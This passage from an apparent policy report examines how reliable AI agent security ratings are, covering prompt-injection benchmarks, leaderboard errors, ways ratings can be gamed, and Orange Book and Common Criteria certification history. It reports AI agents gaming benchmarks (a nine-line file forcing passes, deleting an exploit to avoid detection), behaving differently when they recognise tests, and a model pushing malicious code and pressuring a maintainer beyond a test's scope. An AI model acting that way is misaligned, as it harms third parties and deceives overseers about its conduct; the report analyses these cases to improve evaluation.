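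The ranking of defences also depends on the surface tested. On three models in the simulated bank, repeating the user's request after each tool output cut the attack success rate on outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but on descriptions the rate went from 51.1% to 54.6%. AgentDojo's tool filter stopped every attack on both surfaces by withholding tools, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

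### Choosing another benchmark

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and concluded that the rankings showed no sign of agreement. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test indirect prompt injection. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

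To compare more than two rankings at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. One adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, and if they disagree, the totals bunch together. Without ties, the formula is

W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement.

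The reported W of 0.10, based on the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks, is surprisingly low. Four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25, because some models get high or low totals by luck. The reported p-value of 0.94 means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. W may be this low because one of the four rankings is reversed.

The AgentDojo column seems to be the source of the problem. It lists an attack success rate of 100%, the worst possible result, for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Sakib and colleagues found that none of 403 attacks through tool outputs worked on GPT-5.4. The two teams used different attack texts, but that is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%. All three models also resisted all 50 attacks they faced on InjecAgent.

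The mistake could come from a confusing label. Li and colleagues calculate AgentDojo's attack success rate as one minus "security". In the original benchmark, Debenedetti and colleagues' "security function" checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, so a value of 1 means the attack worked. Subtracting that value from one gives the share of attacks that failed. If this is what happened, a reported attack success rate of 100% means that every attack failed.

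Li's paper names a set of tasks that the US government's AI institute added to the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, so Li's team seems to have used a later version, adapted for the testing software Inspect. In a single line, the documentation for that version defines "security" both as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. These are opposites, so the documentation doesn't settle which one a security score measures. But it lists a rate of 8.5% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes 100% for Opus 4.6 hard to believe.

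Li and colleagues noticed the three perfect scores and defended them, arguing that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and that the order of the models is similar across AgentDojo's workplaces. But the similar order doesn't rule out a reversed column, because reversed scores would be just as consistent across workplaces.

The column is therefore probably reversed, though only the original test logs could confirm it. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in the paper, with a correction for ties, shows how much depends on this:

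| AgentDojo column | Kendall's W | Chance that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.19 | 67% |
| Reversed | 0.56 | 1% |

The first row is somewhat above the published 0.10, perhaps partly because of rounding. Reversing the column changes the finding from no agreement to moderate agreement. Li's team presents Grok 4.20 as the safest model on AgentDojo and the most unsafe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but with the column reversed it comes last of the 11 models on all four benchmarks.

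Much of that agreement is about Grok. The other ten models all score zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark can't rank them. For those ten, the remaining three benchmarks have a W of about 0.48 with the AgentDojo column reversed, and unrelated rankings would produce a W at least that high about 17% of the time. The corrected data support the claim that the benchmarks agree on the worst model, but are too weak to show agreement about the rest.

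Some of the disagreements don't depend on the AgentDojo column. Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 42% of the time on InjecAgent, against 2% for the next-worst model, but Llama had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench (16%). Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the safer models on AgentHarm, with 6%, but second worst on ODCV-Bench, with 45%. These results needn't conflict, because a model can reject strangers' instructions and still break rules to meet its user's target. The invoice company should look for a benchmark that covers the failure it is worried about and ignore a general "safety rank".

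Even the same benchmark can give different results when someone else runs it. The documentation for the Inspect version of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues compares its results with the original leaderboard for the same type of attack. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time in the original and 31.4% in the Inspect version. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 7.3% and 8.5%. Claude stayed well ahead, but the gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 23.

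### Testing again a month later

The security company F5 publishes two monthly tables, the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (F5 Labs, 2026). CASI, the Comprehensive AI Security Index, measures resistance to common prompt injections and jailbreaks. ARS, the Agentic Resistance Score, measures how well a model resists teams of AI attackers over many steps. Higher scores are better on both.

Seven models were in the CASI top ten in both May and June 2026. All seven lost points, and 6 of the 21 pairs changed order (29%). The largest fall was from 91.03 to 73.31, for Qwen3.5-122B. Four of the seven stayed in the top ten through August:

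| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

Scores for three developers' models fell and recovered together, which suggests that the test changed more than the models did. GPT-OSS 120B is further evidence, because its weights are public and its developer can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. Its score still fell from 75.78 in April to 64.33 in June, so either the test or the way F5 ran the model must have changed.

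F5 Labs changes the test on purpose. Its notes from 2025 describe a new kind of attack almost every month, such as hiding a harmful request inside a maths problem. In August 2025, a new set of 10,000 attack prompts lowered the average CASI score by 12.5%. The changes are justified because attackers keep inventing new methods and, as NIST argues, security tests need to keep up.

Readers can't tell whether a score fell because the test got harder or because the model got weaker. In the notes beside the June 2026 table, F5 Labs wrote that the Qwen models were "surrendering" points, as if the models had become worse, and gave no cause. In July it called a 13-point rise for GPT-5.5 the most dramatic improvement of the month. F5 could separate the two causes by running a fixed set of old attacks alongside the new ones and reporting both scores. If only the score on the new attacks fell, customers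 would know that their model hadn't changed.

Grok 4's score changed the most. In August 2025 F5 Labs gave it 3.32, the lowest CASI score it had recorded. Two months later Grok 4 scored 76.06 and was in the top ten, although the attacks had supposedly become harder. In its October comments on Grok, F5 discussed the benefits of reasoning but not the 73-point rise. When a later Grok model did well in April 2026, F5 said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour had changed permanently or whether xAI, the developer, had rewritten the model's standing instructions. A company that chose Grok because of that score could lose the protection if xAI changed those instructions.

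The agent scores have the opposite problem, since many didn't change at all. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an ARS of 87.34 in every monthly table from July 2025 to June 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 94.57 from November to June, while its CASI score changed almost every month. Attacks by AI agents involve a lot of chance, so twelve separate tests would be very unlikely to give the same score to two decimal places. F5 Labs most likely carried the old scores forward, though it doesn't say so in its notes for those months.

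Carrying scores forward saves money, but it puts old and new results in the same ranking. A model tested in June 2026 may have faced better attacks than Phi-4 did a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ARS of 98.05 in each table from December to March, then dropped off the list and returned in August with 88.71, more than nine points lower. F5 could show which results are old by adding a column with the date of each model's last test.

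The archive also contains a mistake. The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to April's. In May, F5 Labs gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's February score as 98.06, which would have placed it second in the February table, but the table doesn't list the model. Someone probably pasted April's results over February's.

According to F5 Labs, OpenAI's GPT-5 base and mini models rose by about 30 points between February and April, from the low-to-mid 50s to the mid-to-high 80s. But in January, GPT-5 had scored 81.98 and GPT-5 Mini 85.80. If all these figures are right, both models lost around 30 points in a month and regained them by April. Nobody outside F5 can check this without the lost table of February results.

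F5 Labs' "top ten" doesn't always include the ten highest-scoring models or rank them by score. F5 reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.15 in May, enough for second place, but the May table omits it. In August, F5 listed Claude Opus 5 second, above two models with higher scores. Buyers should rely on the scores rather than the positions, and shouldn't assume that a missing model did badly.

### Chance

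Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time on one agent and 6% of the time on another. If testers try 50 attacks on each, the safer agent ranks higher 59% of the time, the two tie 17% of the time, and the more dangerous agent ranks higher 24% of the time. With 1,000 attacks on each, the more dangerous agent ranks higher only about 2% of the time.

The more agents a ranking includes, the more likely it is that at least one will score far from its true rate by chance. If ten equally secure agents each have a true attack success rate of 5% and each faces 50 attacks, there is a 55% chance that at least one gets a perfect 0% and a 66% chance that at least one gets 10% or more. A vendor could advertise the perfect score and a competitor could point to the high one, even though the agents are equally secure.

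Several of Li and colleagues' results rest on samples of 50. On InjecAgent, no attacks succeeded against ten models, but the 95% interval for each runs up to 7%. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 scored 4%, with an interval from 1% to 13%, and GLM-5.1 scored 12%, with an interval from 6% to 24%. These data are compatible with no difference between the two models, even though GLM-5.1's score is three times as bad.

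F5 Labs gives scores to two decimal places without margins of error. The variation in a model's score during quiet months is a rough substitute. Between February and May 2026, the scores of three Claude models each varied by about two points. In August, Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were within 0.61 points of each other, so their order is almost no evidence of which is the most secure.

### Changing the judge

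*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in 26,220 undefended attack runs. The agents worked through long computing tasks, such as fixing software or setting up a server, and encountered hostile text in files and command output. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each attack as successful or unsuccessful based on the record of the run.

To check this judge, the researchers had two other language models from different developers judge 2,996 of the runs. The judges ranked the tested models in much the same order, with correlations between 0.917 and 0.945 on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. At that level, roughly one in ten to one in eight pairs of models change order from one judge's ranking to another's. GPT-4o-mini was also slightly lenient towards models from its own developer, by 2.4 percentage points.

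Judges can agree on the ranking and still miss attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human labels on a sample of the runs, using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. The three judges together scored 0.92 against the human consensus. GPT-4o-mini alone, which produced the published rates, scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks. The rates may therefore all be too low, even if the order is about right.

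The order changed more when the researchers replaced the judge with a program that checked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or an altered password. Of the 171 pairs of models, 31 (18%) changed order. GPT-5.4 fell from 5th safest to 16th, because the program found successful attacks in 19.6% of runs and the judge found them in 12.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1st to 7th.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Sonnet ranked first partly because many of its runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Its 3.2% attack success rate therefore shouldn't count as evidence of security.

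All of these runs used the same simple harness. The researchers then took successful attacks and replayed them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Part of the drop is probably chance, since each attack was selected after a single success and some would have failed on a second try even in the original harness. But the share that worked again also differed between models, from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex to 35.7% for Gemini-3-Flash in Claude Code. The researchers warn that rankings may not carry over from one harness to another.

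### What stays the same

The replays also suggest that large differences between models persist in a new harness. In Claude Code, multiplying each model's original attack success rate by the share of its attacks that worked again gives about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Gemini-3-Flash, the same order as before. GPT-5-Nano, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini also keep their original order in Codex. This is a rough check because it leaves out attacks that would work only in the new harness.

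Large differences between models also remained when the judge changed. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini were the two most vulnerable models whether Nguyen and colleagues used the language model or the program as the judge. On both measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano stayed below 9%, and Gemini's rate was at least four times theirs.

A Claude model has had the highest CASI score in F5's tables every month from May 2025 to August 2026, excluding the faulty February table, though which Claude model comes first has changed repeatedly. The gap between the leaders and the weaker models can also be much larger than the monthly changes in score. In March 2026, F5 Labs gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 96.61 and GLM-5 a score of 37.56, a gap more than three times the largest fall by any model between May and June. Grok 4's sudden rise shows that a model can leave the bottom group quickly,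 so even a bad score needs to be recent.

Bad scores are generally safer to act on than good ones. Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-V3 followed the attacker's instructions in more than 45% of cases on both surfaces that Sakib and colleagues tested, tool outputs and tool descriptions. A buyer who saw only one of those results would have had enough reason not to let the model process invoices from strangers. Attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool descriptions succeeded 29.4% of the time, which a buyer could not have predicted from its perfect score on tool outputs.

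## How can a security rating be gamed?

A vendor can improve its security score without making its agent safer, and it has more reason to do so once sales depend on the score. Suppose a city will pay $2 million for an invoice agent, but only if fewer than 5% of attacks succeed when the agent is tested. A vendor whose agent is fooled by 6% of attacks could spend a year making it harder to fool, or a week working out how to get 4.9% on the test. Without the contract, the lower figure would have brought the vendor only some good publicity. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

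No published study appears to document a vendor rigging an agent security rating. Much of the evidence of gaming comes from leaderboards that rank models' capabilities, because a lot of money has depended on those for years.

### Training on the published attacks

Once attacks are public, a vendor can train its model to reject them. This is legitimate, since real attackers also copy published attacks. But the score becomes misleading if the model learns to reject those messages and little else.

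The clearest measurement of gaming comes from a capability leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of data with the same training budget. On a test set of Arena-style prompts, a model trained without Arena data had a win rate of 23.5%, while one trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9%. The extra Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

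A rater can make gaming harder by keeping its test set secret, as Trajectory Labs did when it tested Claude Code for Anthropic. Snyk's RiskDB gets some of the same protection because its attacks are new in each run. But Hofer and colleagues take some of their scenarios from public benchmarks, so a vendor could still practise on those tasks.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Li's team probably reversed the AgentDojo column, a mistake that would have been much harder to spot if the benchmark's code and documentation had been secret.

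Secret test attacks also leak, because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, so testing it sends the attacks to the developer. According to Singh and colleagues, developers that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt the models receive. A rater could run the model on neutral computers instead, but a developer that guards its model closely may refuse. Otherwise the rater has to retire attacks after using them and pay people to invent more.

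### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena let some companies test several models privately and publish only the result they liked. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic labs.

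A company can raise its score by submitting several models and keeping the best result, even when the models are identical. Singh's team submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so the gap could easily be chance, but a company could have kept the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

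The size of the advantage from testing many variants is less certain. In the paper's simulations, one estimate is a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another is about 50 points from testing 20. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

The same trick would work on a security test. Suppose a vendor has 27 versions of an agent, all with a true attack success rate of 5%, and tests each with 50 attacks. There is an 88% chance that at least one version scores 0%. With 1,000 attacks per version, the best of the 27 would typically score a little under 4%, which would be enough to win the city's contract comfortably.

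Security competitions could let developers game their ratings. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's contests include unreleased models, and the 2025 table lists some models under code names. A developer could therefore wait for the results before deciding which version to sell or put its name to. No published evidence shows that any developer has done this.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result, including results for private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. A security rater could do the same by registering every submission before testing it. But developers also use private tests to find weaknesses in drafts. If every bad draft goes on the public record, they may stop sending drafts to outsiders, and more of those weaknesses will reach customers.

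A milder rule would require publishing only the number of versions tested alongside the final score, so that readers could discount a score picked from 27 versions. None of the ratings described so far appears to keep a public register of this kind. Registration also can't limit testing on a public benchmark such as AgentDojo, which a vendor can run privately as often as it likes.

### Choosing the tester or the configuration

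A vendor can also test one version on many benchmarks and publish only the best results. Li and colleagues count 40 agent safety benchmarks published from 2023 to 2026, with inconsistent threat models and incompatible metrics. A vendor could advertise a perfect score on tool outputs, like GPT-5.4's, and leave out a much worse score on tool descriptions.

A vendor can game a rating by submitting its product with stricter settings than customers will get. It might submit an invoice agent with every safeguard on and the payment tool restricted, then sell it with looser defaults because customers find the strict version annoying. If the vendor is paying for the test, it can also hire a firm with less skilled attackers.

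Raters can prevent much of this by choosing the configuration themselves, as the AI Risk Quadrant and RiskDB do. But a standard setup like RiskDB's leaves out the safeguards a vendor has built around its model, so the vendor gets no credit for good ones. Buyers can also ask for a list of every outside security test the vendor commissioned in the past year. Asking takes little effort, but they have to rely on the vendor's honesty unless the contract penalizes leaving tests out.

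### Getting a good score without doing the work

Li and colleagues found that agent benchmarks often measure only safety, which lets an agent appear secure by refusing tasks. RiskDB has the same weakness because Hofer and colleagues check whether agents complete ordinary tasks but leave the results out of the risk score. A model that refused everything would score 0, the best possible result.

The remedy is to publish a usefulness score beside the security score, as AgentDojo does. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and its agent hands 30% of them back to a clerk, who spends five minutes on each. The company can weigh those 25 hours of monthly work against the fraud it expects to avoid. The rater has to write and maintain ordinary tasks as varied as the customer's, because a very cautious agent will look useful if the tasks are too easy. Purchasing departments also have to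 compare two numbers instead of one.

#### Scoring programs that agents can fool

Agents can get high scores on capability benchmarks without doing the tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI system that looks for loopholes in agent benchmarks. BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

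One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software. The scoring program runs its tests in a container that includes files the agent has created, and it accepts the results without checking them. BenchJack added a nine-line file that changed every result to a pass.

Models sometimes find loopholes without BenchJack's help. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the project's history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

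Other checks found less cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's test logs. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs, usually by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On two public benchmarks, the lower bound for each kind of cheating was 0.3% or less.

An agent could cheat on a security test by hiding the harm it did, whereas on a capability test it cheats by appearing to have finished the job. For example, a coding agent with full control of the test computer could delete the evidence that it stole a file before the scoring program checks for it. No published case shows this distorting a security rating, but Wang and colleagues mention an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it, to avoid detection.

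Benchmark designers can keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach. Wang's team offers them a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions and a procedure in which BenchJack attacks the benchmark, another AI agent patches it, and BenchJack attacks again. On four well-designed benchmarks, three rounds cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four reached zero. On others, including SWE-bench Verified, the patch stopped the original trick but BenchJack found a way around the patch. Those benchmarks need a redesign, which makes their new scores no longer comparable with the old ones.

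Model developers can also check their own results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes loopholes in all four agent benchmarks that the developers used. They patched the benchmarks, searched their runs for the known tricks and found no significant cheating. They also offered the patches to the benchmarks' maintainers so that competitors could use them. To confirm the result, an outsider would need the full records of the runs, which can contain secret test material.

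### Changing the product after the test

After earning a good score, a vendor can loosen a filter that customers dislike or switch to a cheaper model. Singh and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that customers received the version it ranked. In F5's security tables, a change in standing instructions may explain one of Grok's good scores. Vendors can make such changes without bad intent, because they have many ordinary reasons to update a product.

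A rater can respond by buying the live product through an ordinary customer account and attacking it without warning. F5's monthly updates and the quarterly ones that Dziemian and colleagues plan are scheduled tests, not surprise inspections of finished products. A surprise test costs money, and the rater may need the vendor's permission in advance to attack its systems legally. A general permission in the rating agreement would meet that legal need without revealing the test date.

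Small retests also cause false alarms. Suppose a rater retests 100 products every quarter with 50 attacks each, and flags any product on which five or more succeed. If every product still has a true attack success rate of 4%, the rater will raise about 20 false alarms a year. It needs a second, larger test before it accuses anyone, and customers remain exposed in the meantime.

### Models that recognise a test

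A score can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. This can happen without the vendor's intent or knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the problem while investigating an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

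Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 simulated scenarios to test how often eight models would do something similar. Each model had a cybersecurity challenge to solve and a record of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. The scenarios test an agent's own conduct, not its resistance to prompt injection, but the results of both kinds of test are hard to interpret for the same reason.

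| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. The possibility of being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, also appeared much more often in their written reasoning. It appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs.

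Anthropic may have made its newer models better behaved, in which case they would also attack less in real work. Or the newer models may behave well mainly when they think someone is checking. Either would produce the same low numbers in the table, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. The newer models' reasons are consistent with a real improvement, but a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might give the same ones.

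As a rough calculation, suppose Opus 5 would attack as often as Mythos 5 when it didn't recognise the test, and never when it did. It would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring the rate from 60% down to 1%, so some real improvement seems likely. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so this calculation can't rule out the second reading.

Detecting a test doesn't always improve a model's score. GPT-6 Astra labelled its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, yet it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A model that treats its targets as fake may attack them because the attack would harm no one, while one that detects a test of its conduct may be more careful. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has labelled the situation a simulation. OpenAI has also said that its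 newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

More realistic tests would help, but they can put people at risk. The July test connected a model to the real internet, and the model targeted real people. The institute's later scenarios used simulated tools, which are safer but easier to recognise as tests. To test an invoice agent, a rater could copy a real mailbox, with typing errors and half-finished conversations, and connect the agent to a payment system that moves no money. Raters could also publish how often each model identified a scenario as a possible test, as the institute did. None of the security ratings described earlier appears to include that figure.

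### Who pays the rater?

Raters have financial incentives that could bias their results. When a vendor pays for a test, as Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, a harsh report could lose the tester future work. A firm that sells protection has the opposite incentive, because alarming results help it find buyers. It may also choose attacks that its own product stops. Snyk, Lakera, F5, Gray Swan and Adversa AI all publish scores or rankings and also sell security products or services. These incentives don't prove that their results are wrong, and people who sell defences often know the most about attacks.

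A rater that takes no money from vendors can still depend on them for access. A leaderboard without the best-known models attracts few readers, so its organisers have a reason to keep large developers happy. That may help explain why Chatbot Arena offered private testing to only some companies. Singh and colleagues also found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small developer. Developers get more user data when their models appear more often.

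Many leading AI developers and the UK institute supported Gray Swan's 2025 challenge. Such support pays for a bigger contest with better attackers. Sponsorship would be more worrying if a sponsor could choose the scenarios or withdraw its model after seeing the results, so organisers should publish the sponsorship terms.

Developers sometimes see findings before the public does. The UK institute and Anthropic shared results during their investigations of the July incident and published their reports on the same day. Early sharing lets a developer correct errors and fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but it also gives the developer time to prepare a favourable account and perhaps press for softer wording. The institute is giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for its own review.

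A rater given early access to a model can still publish unfavourable findings about it. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and then reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model misbehaved more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But the institute is publicly funded, so it can risk annoying a developer more easily than a firm that depends on testing contracts for income.

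A rating agreement could give the vendor, say, two weeks to correct factual errors but no power to block or delay publication after that. Buyers or insurers could also pool money to pay for tests, so that no vendor chooses its own examiner. But they would take on a cost that vendors now cover, and companies that contributed nothing could still read the published scores. Insurers would also have their own interest in the results, since a harsh rating could help them justify a higher premium.

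## What happened when governments required certified products?

When governments told agencies to buy certified products, vendors put more products through certification, but there is little evidence that those products were harder to attack. Evaluations took so long that agencies often had to choose between a certified old version and an uncertified new one. The United States has tried this approach with operating systems, encryption and cloud services.

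### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, and revised it in 1985. The department wanted computers that could hold both secret and unclassified material and keep users from seeing anything above their clearance. It had been paying contractors to build such systems but, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), decided instead to grade the products that commercial vendors were already selling. Lipner had reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later worked for a vendor, Microsoft.

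The table lists the main requirements of each class, based on Lipner and on Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook.

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None |
| C1 | Control over which groups of users can open a file |
| C2 | The same control for individual users, a log of their actions, and no leftover data from deleted files in new ones |
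| B1 | Secrecy labels on all data, which users cannot override |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, and testing that includes attempts to break in |
| B3 | A minimal, tamper-resistant security core |
| A1 | Formal proof that the core's specification matches the model |

The National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated the products at public expense. An evaluation could take two or three years, according to Anderson, so certified products were usually one or two generations behind the ones on general sale.

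Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft of the criteria listed RACF, IBM's security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 it earned only C1, apparently because it didn't stop new files from containing old data. The Orange Book asked for little design documentation at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but their own programmers didn't use.

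### "C2 by '92"

The Orange Book's creators expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up. Few moved up, because few customers wanted the higher classes. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. That year the computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product for lack of a market.

The government settled for a lower rating, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors responded late. Lipner's figures show six completed evaluations in 1992, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Of the 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, 46 came after 1992. Some evaluations covered new versions of the same product, so there were fewer products than evaluations.

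Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 but did not complete its C2 evaluation until December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). Its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale eleven weeks later, so an agency that wanted a certified version of Windows got one just as it became obsolete. Microsoft also described C2 as the highest rating a general-purpose operating system could achieve, although Multics, one of the two systems Lipner mentions, had reached B2 years earlier.

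### The Common Criteria

In the late 1990s an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and similar national schemes, so that a vendor no longer needed a separate evaluation in each country. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains the scheme's main terms.

A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall, without specifying how to meet them. A security target is the vendor's document describing what one product's security functions do and where customers should use the product. The vendor can claim that its target follows a protection profile, but doesn't have to. GAO defines the evaluation assurance level, which runs from 1 to 7, as the amount of analysis and testing. At level 1 the evaluator tests whether the functions work, and at level 7 the vendor also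 needs a formally verified design.

A higher level therefore means that an evaluator checked the vendor's claims more thoroughly, but those claims can be modest. Suppose the vendor of an invoice agent claims only that the agent pays suppliers on an approved list. An evaluator would check that claim more carefully at level 4 than at level 2, but the agent could earn a certificate at either level even if a forged invoice can change an approved supplier's account number. A competing agent with a level 2 certificate might be the safer choice if its security target covers changes to account numbers.

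Anderson compares three protection profiles, all at level 4 with small additions. The smartcard profile dealt mostly with keeping the chip's design secret, although most attacks didn't depend on knowing it. The cash machine profile missed many well-known problems. The third, a German profile for doctors' and nurses' identity cards, covered the likely attacks in detail. A buyer who looked only at the level would have thought all three equally good.

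Certificates could also cover a configuration that hardly anyone used. Anderson reports that Windows and Linux were typically certified as workstations with no network connection or removable media.

### The 2006 review

From July 2002, US policy required certified security products in national security systems. Agencies could get case-by-case permission to comply later if the certified products didn't meet their needs or lacked current technology. This exception was sensible, but it weakened the rule most for fast-changing technology.

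GAO surveyed 24 agencies, 18 of which had bought certified products. Ten of the 18 complained that the official list didn't have the latest versions, and seven said it lacked products they needed. Vendors could have a new version certified by submitting only the changes for review, but had to join a separate programme to do so.

Before testing began, vendors spent about six months on average preparing documents. They negotiated the price with a laboratory, and some raised their own costs by including features that agencies might not need. The mandate also created more demand for evaluations than the programme had staff to handle. The number of products under evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. Meanwhile, the programme lost about ten of the specialists who checked the laboratories' work, and training a replacement took one to two years.

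Almost four years into the mandate, GAO found no measure of whether the programme worked. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found, but the programme hadn't collected them because of confidentiality agreements with vendors. Lipner writes that evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. He cites a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's own conference, so the criticism also came from within the Common Criteria community, but he gives no figures comparing the two groups.

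### Evaluators paid by vendors

Under the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it planned to use itself, whereas under the Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) argues that this encourages vendors to look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. A government body issues the certificate and can revoke a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case where this had happened. Stricter laboratories complained to the researchers about losing business.

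One example is the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal that vendors advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could hide a recording device in a compartment at the back, and then needed only to cut a small hole and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried customers' PINs unencrypted. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work. The case therefore shows how easily a vendor can use a scheme's reputation to promote a product that hasn't gone through the full process, but it is weaker evidence about products that have.

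Anderson, who worked on both sources, is one of the scheme's harshest critics, and he admits that people call him in only when something has gone wrong. But his criticism of the incentives is persuasive because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. He also describes an alternative that NASA used for crewed space flight. It hired a competitor of the company that built the system and tied the competitor's pay to the number of bugs it found.

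### The 2014 reform

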